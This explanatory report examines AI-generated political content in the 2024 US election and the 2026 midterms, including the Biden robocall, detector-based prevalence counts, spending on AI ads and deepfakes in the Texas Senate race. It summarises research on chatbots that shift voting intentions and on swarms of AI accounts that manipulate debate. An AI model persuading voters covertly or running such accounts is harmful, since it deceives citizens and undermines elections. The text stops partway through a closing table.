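# AI-generated political content and platform manipulation in the 2024 and 2028 US elections

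## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, became easily available to the public in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The election of 5 November 2024, in which Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris, was therefore the first presidential election in which almost anyone with an internet connection could use such software to make political material. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028. The midterm elections for Congress and many state governorships took place between the two, on 3 November 2026. Researchers, campaign professionals and journalists disagree about how much anyone can learn about 2028 from the experience of 2024.

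### From one "AI election" to the next

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false information, spread by mistake or on purpose, as the most severe risk the world faced over the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. In April, Hetzner (2024) quoted Julius van de Laar, a strategist and former Obama campaign aide, who expected a few counties in a few states to decide the presidency and thought that "AI might just make the difference". He added that a free tool could already produce fake robocalls with almost no effort.

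In *What happened to the 'AI election'?*, Parsons listed a few well-known incidents from 2024, including a robocall that mimicked Joe Biden's voice, and found no clear sign that AI had changed the outcome. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies digital campaigning at Syracuse University, told Parsons that AI was "a red herring" compared with the larger volume of ordinary election misinformation. Others were less ready to draw a conclusion. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the public had no full picture of the 2016 election until about 2018, after a federal investigation. Eric Wengrowski, who runs a company that watermarks AI content, said that nobody had a good way of measuring the effects of deepfakes. Researchers saw no large effect in 2024, but their methods might have missed a moderate one.

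The warnings returned in December 2025, now backed by experiments. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) summarised work by David Rand and colleagues, who had people talk with AI chatbots during the 2024 US campaign and before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They found that the conversations could shift attitudes and voting intentions. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the chatbots were more effective than video or television advertisements. In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that fleets of AI-controlled accounts could manipulate public debate at a speed and cost that human-run operations cannot match.

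Schroeder and colleagues wrote of "upcoming elections" and gave no year. *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a statement from the University of British Columbia, where one of them works, suggested that the next election could be the proving ground. For the presidency, that is 2028. In August 2026, Axios illustrated *We're headed toward the first true AI election* (2026) with an animated campaign button on which the year 2028 breaks up into ones and zeros. Two months earlier, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) had called the midterms the first cycle in which deepfakes would play a significant role. Commentators have now described three elections in a row as some version of the "first", which is a good reason to want a firmer standard than that label.

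### The terms

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. One example is a video made during the 2026 campaign by the team of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appears to say words he never spoke (The Express Tribune, 2026). An AI-generated picture of an imaginary crowd at the border is synthetic media but not a deepfake.

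A recommender system is the software that decides which posts each user of a platform sees, and in what order, so publishing a post does not guarantee it an audience. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the use of groups of accounts that hide who runs them and act together to mislead. For example, one office abroad might run fifty accounts that pose as Ohio pensioners. In the older form that Schroeder and colleagues describe, the accounts repeat the same material on a schedule and inflate its engagement figures until the recommender system shows it more widely. Platform manipulation is a broader term that covers both these outside efforts and the choices of a platform's owner, who can change the ranking directly.

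### From a fake video to an election result

For AI-generated content or platform manipulation to change who wins, six things have to happen. Someone has to make the content, and a voter has to see or hear it. It has to change what the voter believes or how willing they are to vote. That change has to last until election day, and the other side must not cancel it out. Finally, enough of the changed votes have to fall where the race is close.

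The second step, exposure, is where much political material dies. The best-known case comes from 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues recount that 1% of users saw 70% of what it posted, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. (They do not conclude that the operation simply failed, since it also aimed to spread confusion and distrust, which a measure of opinions and turnout would not necessarily pick up.)

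Researchers express the third step as a persuasion effect, the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people who got a message and comparable people who did not. They usually give it in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 43% is 3 percentage points. People's beliefs can change without their votes changing. In the American experiment by Rand and colleagues, Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump on average. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote and mostly made them feel a little warmer about the candidate they opposed. A month later the effect had weakened but not disappeared, which matters for the fourth step.

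If both parties buy the same tool and use it equally well, each offsets a good part of the other's gains. A journalist who exposes a fake, or a candidate who answers it, can also offset much of its effect.

The last step is peculiar to the American system. Nearly all states give all their electoral college votes to the candidate who wins the most votes there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win. A million extra votes in California or Tennessee would probably not change the result. The decisive margin is the number of votes in the closest deciding states that would have had to change to give the other candidate the presidency, and it can be very small. Biden won the national vote in 2020 by more than 7 million, but Hetzner notes that his lead in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin together was just 44,000. If Trump had carried all three, the electoral college would have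 tied and the House would have chosen the president. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two, so about 22,000 switchers in the right places would have been enough for that tie.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. One candidate wins a state with 4 million voters by 30,000 votes in each of two elections. The loser's supporters make 50 fake videos in the first election and 5,000 in the second, when the tools are cheaper.

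| | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| Fake videos made | 50 | 5,000 |
| Voters who see at least one | 400,000 | 480,000 |
| Of these, voters who might still change their minds | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Votes changed at first (1 percentage point) | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Votes still changed on election day (half) | 500 | 600 |
| Votes that the other side's videos win back | 300 | 400 |
| Net votes changed | 200 | 200 |

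Production rises a hundredfold, but the audience rises by a fifth because the new videos mostly compete with one another for the same viewing time. Three quarters of the viewers have already made up their minds. The other side has the same cheap tools and also makes more videos. The loser gains 200 votes in both elections but needs 15,001.

Improvements at later stages do affect the result. Suppose that in the second election the videos had changed 10 voters in every 100 instead of one, with everything else the same. The net gain would have been 5,600 votes, still well short, but 28 times as large. If the other side had improved by as much, it would have won back 4,000 in total, and the net gain would have shrunk to 2,000. This is why the number of deepfakes in circulation, though the easiest figure to collect, is such a poor guide to results. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who argue in *Don't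 Panic Yet* that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, base much of their case on how hard it is to reach the intended audience and persuade it.

### Degree and kind

People who warn about AI and elections often disagree about what is new without saying so. In AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*, Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, acknowledges that electoral trickery is ancient but sees AI as "a step change from the past". CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* describes AI as mostly magnifying old threats rather than creating new types, at least for the midterms.

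A difference in kind here means a change in how influence works, or in its size, large enough that evidence from 2024 no longer predicts the effect. With a difference in degree, the quantities grow, but someone who understood 2024 would still be roughly right. The definition is based on prediction because that is what the 2024 evidence is for. Researchers can scale their 2024 measurements to estimate the effect of a difference in degree, but doing so for a difference in kind will give them an estimate that is too high or too low, perhaps by a lot.

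Whether AI makes a difference in kind is a separate question from how much harm it does. In a race as close as Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin were in 2020, a modest difference in degree could change the result. A new kind of influence might change no results and still do other damage, for instance to people's trust in what they read.

Four tests help to tell the two apart. They are this report's own, not an established standard, and only the conclusion applies them.

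**Is there a channel that barely existed in 2024?** A channel is a route by which political content reaches voters, such as television advertisements, text messages or social media feeds. A channel that a few enthusiasts used in 2024 and much of the electorate uses in 2028 would count as a difference in kind, because the behaviour of early adopters is not a safe guide to that of the whole electorate. New tools on an old channel would not count. For example, existing research on attack advertisements still applies to one that AI made in an afternoon.

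**Is the effect per person outside the range that campaigns already achieve?** Advertisements, phone calls and door-to-door visits all have some persuasive effect, and campaigns have paid for them for decades. Researchers cannot directly compare how someone rates a candidate minutes after an experiment with how someone votes weeks after seeing an advertisement. The people they recruit to talk with a chatbot may also be very different from the people who would start such a conversation themselves. Once researchers account for these differences, an effect that looks enormous in the laboratory can fall within the usual range or remain outside it.

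**Can opponents, journalists and researchers still see the content and answer it?** Anyone can record a television advertisement and reply to it the same evening. Harris told Parsons that generative AI might produce more personalised misinformation, concentrated in targeted advertisements and encrypted messaging services, where outsiders see very little. If that happens, opposing messages would be much less likely to cancel out, since a campaign cannot rebut a claim it does not know about. Researchers would also be unable to measure the content, so an absence of recorded incidents would mean less in 2028 than it did in 2024.

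**Has a safeguard that limited the harm in 2024 disappeared?** The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, interviewed campaign professionals after 2024 and concluded that companies' own policies had helped prevent nefarious uses of AI, and that those norms were now crumbling. If the policies did help, they partly explain why 2024 was quiet, and that year is a poor guide to an election without them. But a lapsed rule matters here only if there is evidence that it was preventing harm.

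### Judging an election that has not happened

The 2028 elections have not happened yet, so every statement about them is an inference, and many of the people who issue the warnings are careful about this. Jonas Kunst, a co-author of the swarms paper, said in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), "We're not predicting outcomes". UBC's other statement describes full-scale swarms as still theoretical.

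Expert forecasts are one substitute for observation, though they are still opinion, however well informed. *AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which specialists rate a set of statements and then rate again those on which they disagreed. Sixty-three experts from eight fields proposed the statements, and 47 of them rated the list. They judged 29 of 41 threats from AI swarms likely within two years, a period that includes November 2028. They rated swayed elections as both the most severe threat and the least likely.

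The 2026 midterms are the closest available evidence about 2028, because they took place with recent tools and under recent platform rules, and campaigns were willing to take advantage of both. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) gives a first verdict in its title. Its most striking case is James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won a Senate seat in Texas. His win doesn't settle whether deepfakes affected votes, because he might have won by more or by less without them. Midterms also differ from presidential elections in that turnout is lower, there is no electoral college, and attention is divided among hundreds of contests instead of concentrated on two candidates. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in their ads and have a great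 deal left to try.

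## How much AI-generated political content did voters meet in 2024?

On 21 January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The state's presidential primary, in which each party's voters choose a nominee, was two days away. The voice called Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters "a bunch of malarkey" and said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." People who vote in a primary can also vote in November. The call became the standard example of AI in the 2024 campaign, partly because investigators later documented it in unusual detail.

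### The Biden robocall

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because people know it as Biden's catchphrase. The day before the calls, he sent the script to an acquaintance, who made the recording with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid $150 for the recording. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that the acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, said the job took 20 minutes and cost $1 (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

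Kramer also wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. Biden had stayed off the ballot in a dispute over the primary calendar, and a group of Democrats was asking voters to write in his name. Kramer found the group's treasurer, a former chair of the state party, in campaign finance records and had the calls display that person's number. Strangers began calling back, and the treasurer spent that night and the next day correcting the message.

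Kramer had asked for about 25,000 calls. The company he hired placed 9,581, some of which presumably went to answering machines. Nobody knows how many people listened, how many believed the voice or how many stayed at home because of it. The story was in the news by Monday morning, and the White House confirmed that day that the recording was fake, so many recipients could have learned this before they voted. Biden won the primary on write-in votes.

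Within three weeks of the robocall, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls covered AI voices. It then fined Kramer $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, doubled because of the gravity of the case. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for him, settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported the defence's argument that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and called the robocall "my one good deed this year".

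Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer, who never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He told reporters he would not pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines because they are not binding, according to Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). If someone refuses to pay, the government can collect only if the Justice Department sues and wins, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026).

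Only a few individual reactions are on record. One woman told the treasurer that she had received a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list, according to the FCC. The three voters who sued all realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). They are not a random sample of the people Kramer called, because someone who believed the message would have been less likely to know there was anything to sue about.

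### Counting AI posts on X and Instagram

To measure AI-generated political content on social media, researchers have to collect posts themselves and work out which ones AI made. Two teams did this on a large scale in 2024.

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), Chen, Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California examined 24.7 million posts and about 2.5 million images from July to September 2024. They selected posts that contained election keywords, and classified 12.33% of the images and 1.37% of the texts as AI-generated.

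A small number of accounts shared most of this material. About 88,000 accounts shared at least one AI image, and a tenth of them shared 80% of all the AI images. AI text was even more concentrated, with 3% of the accounts that shared any responsible for 80% of it. Of the 128 accounts whose AI images other users most consistently reposted, 88 had clear political sympathies, with 64 leaning right and 24 left. The equivalent group for text was almost evenly split.

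All these figures depend on the detectors. For images, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a yes-or-no answer on whether each picture was AI-generated. For text, they trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa, on 12,000 human tweets from the 2020 election and 12,000 imitations written by four AI models. They tested both detectors on collections that were half human and half AI. Each achieved an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of AI items that the detector catches with the share of flagged items that really are AI.

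A score of 0.96 sounds like a margin of error of a few percent, but it can hide much larger errors when AI content is rare. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 4% of human images. In a test that is half AI, these false alarms barely matter. In a feed where nine images out of ten are human-made, they add almost four percentage points to the total. Several combinations of false alarms and misses produce the same F1 score, and each implies a different true share:

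| Human items wrongly flagged | AI items caught | True share of AI images if 12.33% are flagged | True share of AI texts if 1.37% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 13.4% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 93% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 96% | 9.1% | impossible |
| 8.3% | 100% | 4.4% | impossible |

If the text detector had wrongly flagged 1.37% of human posts, those errors alone would have exceeded the number of texts it flagged in the last two rows, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower. The true share of AI texts could still be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.5%, and the share of AI images could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%.

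This calculation assumes that the detectors worked as well on real posts as in the tests, which is generous. The human-made images in the test came from a general collection of web pictures, which may have little in common with the screenshots and campaign graphics in election posts. The text detector was trained on unedited AI tweets. GPT-4o also gave no usable answer for nearly a tenth of the images, in some cases because their content was too sensitive, and the researchers left those images out.

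False alarms distort the number of people involved even more. Chen and colleagues report that 23% of users who posted any image posted at least one made by AI. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, someone who posted 20 genuine photographs would have more than a 50% chance of being counted in that 23%.

The second study, *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers 239,526 Instagram election images collected between 5 April and 9 August 2024 through CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts. The collection ended when Meta, which owns Instagram, closed CrowdTangle that August. Provenance, a detector made by OpenAI, flagged 5.2% of the images as AI-generated. It flagged 8.4% of images from the 139 most prominent accounts and 15% of memes, which are images that people adapt and share as jokes or comments.

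Two research assistants checked a random sample of 500 of the images by hand and found that the automatic labels for AI and subject matter were right in roughly 85–92% of cases. That accuracy is weak support for a figure as low as 5.2%, because if 5% of images were AI-generated, a program that always answered "not AI" would be right 95% of the time.

Most election images on X and Instagram were therefore probably not AI-generated, though the exact share is quite uncertain. The studies cover different months and used different detectors, so the gap between 12% and 5% may not be a real difference between the platforms. Neither study includes October or Election Day, when a last-minute fake would have been most dangerous.

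### Posts, views and people deceived

AI's share of election posts can differ greatly from its share of what voters saw, though news reports often treat the two as the same. If 12 of 100 election images are made by AI, and each gets 50 views while each of the others gets 200, AI accounts for 12% of the posts but about 3% of the views. The Instagram data suggest a gap in this direction. After adjusting for follower count and topic, Chang and colleagues found that AI images drew fewer likes and comments than other images, although AI memes did better than other AI images. Likes are only a rough substitute for views, and accounts that use AI may differ from other accounts in ways the researchers could not control for.

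A count of posts can also understate how much AI-generated content voters saw. In July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a fake advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". A count gives Musk's post the same weight as one that a dozen people saw.

X and Instagram can count how often their users saw each post, but neither research team reported what share of all views went to AI content. David Evan Harris, the Berkeley researcher, told Parsons that the public might never have a full account of deepfakes in 2024 unless governments required the platforms to cooperate.

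Nobody measured how many people AI-generated fakes deceived. Researchers would have needed to know who saw a particular fake, whether they thought it was real, and what they would have believed without it. View counts don't show any of this. Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024) mentions AI portraits of Harris in Soviet clothing, which few people can have mistaken for photographs, and a cartoonish image that Trump posted of Taylor Swift endorsing him. Some people may have believed that she had endorsed him, and others will have seen a joke, but the view count would include both groups.

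Much of this material may not have been meant to deceive. Zeve Sanderson, who studies digital politics at New York University, told Michigan Public that people shared such images to make their own candidate look noble or the opponent look evil, which they could already do with photo editing, though with more effort. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, believed that the images had affected people's thinking. His view was an informed impression, and Sanderson cautioned that researchers still lacked a rigorous account of who had used generative AI at scale and for what.

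### What the catalogues recorded

Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff of Purdue University set up the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database to collect known cases, and introduced it in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). Tuquero reported that most of the incidents were satire, followed by attempts to damage someone's reputation and then entertainment. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, an analysis of the database in Tech Policy Press, found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the total, even around elections.

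Whether content is satire depends on what its maker intended, which people may not know when they see it reshared. Musk, for example, did not say that the Harris voice clone he shared was made as a parody.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the technology magazine's list of cases from elections around the world in 2024. Half of the cases involved no deceptive intent. The analysis counted a case as deceptive if, for example, someone used AI to show a candidate saying something the candidate had not said. It counted parodies, candidates' open use of AI and chatbots' wrong answers to genuine questions as not deceptive. Cases counted as not deceptive can still be harmful, since a voter who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot is misinformed.

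Catalogues like these are much better at showing what kinds of fakes exist than how many. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* found that deepfakes and engagement with them surged shortly before important campaign events. Its data set holds 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024, or about one a day. The detector that Chen and colleagues used flagged roughly 275,000 images on X in three months. Most of those images probably were not deepfakes, since an AI picture of an eagle and a flag shows no real person, but the difference in scale suggests how selective a hand-made list is.

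Catalogues include a case only if someone has recognised it as AI-generated. This probably favours satire, because a cartoonish meme is easier to recognise than a convincing fake that circulated in a private group. Journalists, however, are more likely to write about alarming fakes than silly ones, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

Lists of fakes also leave out genuine material that politicians dismissed as fake. Trump falsely said that AI had created the crowd at a Harris rally. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can more easily deny real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

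### False stories that needed no AI

Two of the largest false stories of autumn 2024 spread without much help from AI. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and falsehoods circulated about the federal government's relief work after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Tuquero that AI had not driven the spread of either story.

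People made AI pictures of the Springfield animals, and Trump posted some, but the pictures illustrated a claim that people already knew. Generative AI makes convincing images and recordings easier to produce, but neither story depended on them. A presidential candidate can reach tens of millions of people with a speech, and many of his supporters will believe a claim because he made it. Trump's repeated claim that immigrants were entering the country illegally to vote spread the same way. In October, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about non-citizens voting, which is extremely rare.

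People who wanted false footage often had simpler methods than AI. Many of the misleading videos that PolitiFact checked were "cheap fakes", real recordings edited deceptively without AI. Foreign governments' operations relied more on actors. In one video, a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. The woman was not AI-generated, and analysts attributed the video to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. In late September the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the American intelligence office that tracked such operations, said that AI had not "revolutionized" them.

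Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. The figure covers only content the fact-checkers chose to examine, so it doesn't measure how much AI content they missed. It is consistent with the accounts of Schneier and others, who saw AI content as a small part of the many false claims in circulation.

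The companies' restrictions on their tools cannot explain why AI played such a small part in the Springfield story. PolitiFact tried Meta's image generator and easily got pictures that could have supported the claim.

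## What changed when campaigns took up AI video in the 2026 midterms?

The AI content that drew the most attention in 2024 reached voters as a phone call or as social media posts, and campaigns hardly used AI in their paid ads. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns and political groups spent about $187 million showing ads made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes that figure from Tuquero's report for Poynter, a journalism institute, and gives it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

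### How the count grew

The figures go back to the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. It published running totals during the year:

| | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
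| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% (probably of spending) | not given |

Deck gives the 90% in the last row as a share of ads, but that is hard to reconcile with October's figures. About 42 of the 220 ads on the October list were not Republican, so the list would have had to grow to at least 420 ads in about three weeks for Republicans to reach 90%. Spending rose by little more than a third in that time. The 90% would fit easily as a share of spending, since the Republican share was already 88% in October.

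The Wesleyan Media Project may list an ad because it carries a disclaimer about AI, or because journalists or the tracking company AdImpact have reported that it contains AI material. The project's staff also flag ads that look AI-made, and the team then checks them. According to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the list covers broadcast television, streaming on connected televisions and digital advertising, and AdImpact estimates what each ad cost to show.

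This method misses any AI ad that is unlabeled, looks ordinary and gets no press coverage. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that it could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one in the race for governor of Maine in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. It misses less obvious uses because viewers have no reason to suspect them. For example, Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that an ad may use AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake.

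The list also leaves out videos that nobody pays to show. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, from the polling site FiftyPlusOne, describes how Spencer Pratt, a candidate in this year's California primaries, became prominent partly through widely shared AI videos. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared some himself. A video like that may reach more people than a television ad, but it adds nothing to the spending total.

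In another respect the total is too high, because the project counts all the money spent showing an ad, even if AI made only a few seconds of it. Most of the $187 million went to television stations and platforms, as it would have for any other ad, so the total measures how widely campaigns showed AI material but is a poor guide to what they paid for the technology.

Some of the increase in the count between May and September came from a more thorough search. When the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first total in May, its staff had only just begun checking ads for signs of AI and had not finished checking those already on air. The September count included their findings. But 20 of the 33 ads on the May list had first appeared since the beginning of April, so use was already rising quickly before the search improved.

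### The comparison with 2024

The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle. The "more than 3,000 times" figure comes from dividing $187 million by $50,000, which gives 3,740. That ratio is only as reliable as the 2024 figure, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone searched as thoroughly in 2024 as in 2026.

In May 2026 the project described its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis". Two years earlier, campaigns and journalists were less alert to AI in ads, and the tools for finding it were poor. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes how the center's team went through the political ads in Meta's and Google's public libraries by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". The team tried to export the ads and search them by keyword,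 but the platforms had left the AI labels out of the exported data. The team found 71 examples of AI use, many of which were already national news.

If the project had missed a single $200,000 ad in 2024, the increase would fall from 3,740 times to about 750. Even if it had missed 99% of spending in 2024 and none in 2026, spending would still have grown 37-fold. The multiple of 3,000 is therefore too sensitive to missed ads to be worth repeating. But campaigns did go from hardly using AI in paid ads to using it routinely, and no plausible error in the 2024 count would reverse that.

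AI ads were still a small part of the advertising that voters saw. The $187 million is 1.6% of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact forecast in June for political ad spending over the whole 2026 cycle. The share was similar earlier in the year. The $19.7 million in May was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) puts political ad spending at almost $3 billion through 9 August, and the September total for AI ads is less than 3% of that. Since the list is incomplete, the real share must be higher, and in a few races it was probably much higher. Ads from the October list had run in 34 states, but there is no evidence that they were spread evenly.

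### Why mostly Republicans, and why so few labels?

By October, Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Democrats paid for 12% of the ads, and the rest came from independents and issue groups. Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns take up new technology slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. Ridout expects Republican voters to be neutral or favourable towards AI ads because Trump has vocally supported building AI infrastructure. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) adds that the White House set the tone with AI-generated posts praising Trump and attacking his critics. Republicans also told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, but that would be just as true for Democrats, so it doesn't explain why Republicans use AI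 more.

The gap may be narrower than the list suggests. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals said they used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. More Republicans than Democrats reported using it daily. Much of that work, such as drafting scripts or writing fundraising emails, isn't visible in the ads. If Republicans tend to make conspicuous fakes and Democrats tend to use AI in less noticeable ways, as in the handshake, the project will find a larger share of the Republican ads.

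Democrats also made some conspicuous AI videos. The Washington Examiner reported that Jasmine Crockett, a Dallas congresswoman running for the Senate, was criticized for an ad that used AI to make her crowd look bigger.

Fewer than three in ten ads on the October list had an AI disclaimer. No federal law requires one. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) noted that some campaigns disclose AI use voluntarily and that Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory. According to Greenwood, 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) attribute the missing disclosures to this patchwork of state laws. In the September figures, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so ads with more money behind them were less likely to have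 one.

The project's changing method could have produced the rise in unlabelled ads, from about half in May to nearly three quarters in October, even if campaigns became no less candid. In May the project relied mainly on disclaimers and news reports, which made labelled ads the easiest to find. Its staff later began to look for ads that merely appeared to be AI-made, which was bound to turn up more unlabelled ones. Even the October share is probably too low, because the project will find almost any ad with a label but miss many without one.

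### The Texas Senate race

Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, used AI against a member of his own party before he used it against a Democrat. In January he shared a partly AI-made video in which John Cornyn, the Republican senator he wanted to replace, dances with Crockett. In the accompanying post, Paxton accused Cornyn of "dancing late into the night with liberal lunatics" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Crockett's campaign complained that the ad attacked her for bipartisanship, which it said most voters appreciate. On 26 May, Paxton defeated Cornyn in a runoff for the Republican nomination.

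James Talarico, a state legislator, was the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas. By mid-April, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats around the country, including one in Michigan styled as a video game. It also made an AI video of Talarico. In June, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) examined an online ad from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. In the ad, an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews' in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. People had viewed it millions of times, though some of them may have lived outside Texas and been unable to vote in the race.

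Paxton's own ad, posted on X, shows a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Probably few viewers mistook the crayon scene for real footage, but some may still have come away thinking the monologue was roughly what Talarico believes. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters can know an ad is AI-made and still be influenced by its false claims, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments.

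Talarico replied that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race" and pointed out that, as a legislator, he had tried to ban deepfakes. He then made the fakes a subject of his campaign. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one ad in which Talarico walks through a dim warehouse among television sets showing the Republican attacks. He denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party or supporting sex-change surgery for children, and says he doesn't need AI "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another ad accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres and included the line "Made by humans, not AI".

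He had some reason to think voters would be receptive. Greenwood reports a poll by the consultants' association's foundation in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But a candidate who spends half a minute of airtime denying that he is a Communist repeats the accusation to everyone watching and loses time he could have used for his own programme. Ridout expects more candidates to be in this position.

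Talarico won. Even without the AI ads, several things were in his favour. Paxton had faced legal and ethical accusations for years, including indictments for securities fraud, though no court convicted him. Senate Republican leaders had backed Cornyn because they thought he would be the stronger candidate in November. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the runoff, while groups supporting Paxton had spent less than $3 million. Trump's political fund had just put in another $10 million to help Paxton.

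Advertisers spent much more after that. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), they spent over $112 million on the Texas race between 8 and 27 September alone, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of it. Paxton spent almost nothing, apart from about $800,000 in joint spending with his party. This makes it even harder to separate the effect of the Bible video, which he could post on X for free, from that of the television ads his allies were running at the same time.

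### What can anyone infer from the results?

After the election, Javaid reported that AI ads had not swayed voters, with Talarico's victory as the most prominent example. His win shows that a barrage of deepfakes does not reliably defeat its target. But Texas was one of several recent contests with prominent AI videos, and the evidence from the others is mixed.

| Contest | AI video | Result |
|---|---|---|
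| Mayor of New York, 2025 | Andrew Cuomo's ads about Zohran Mamdani | Cuomo lost |
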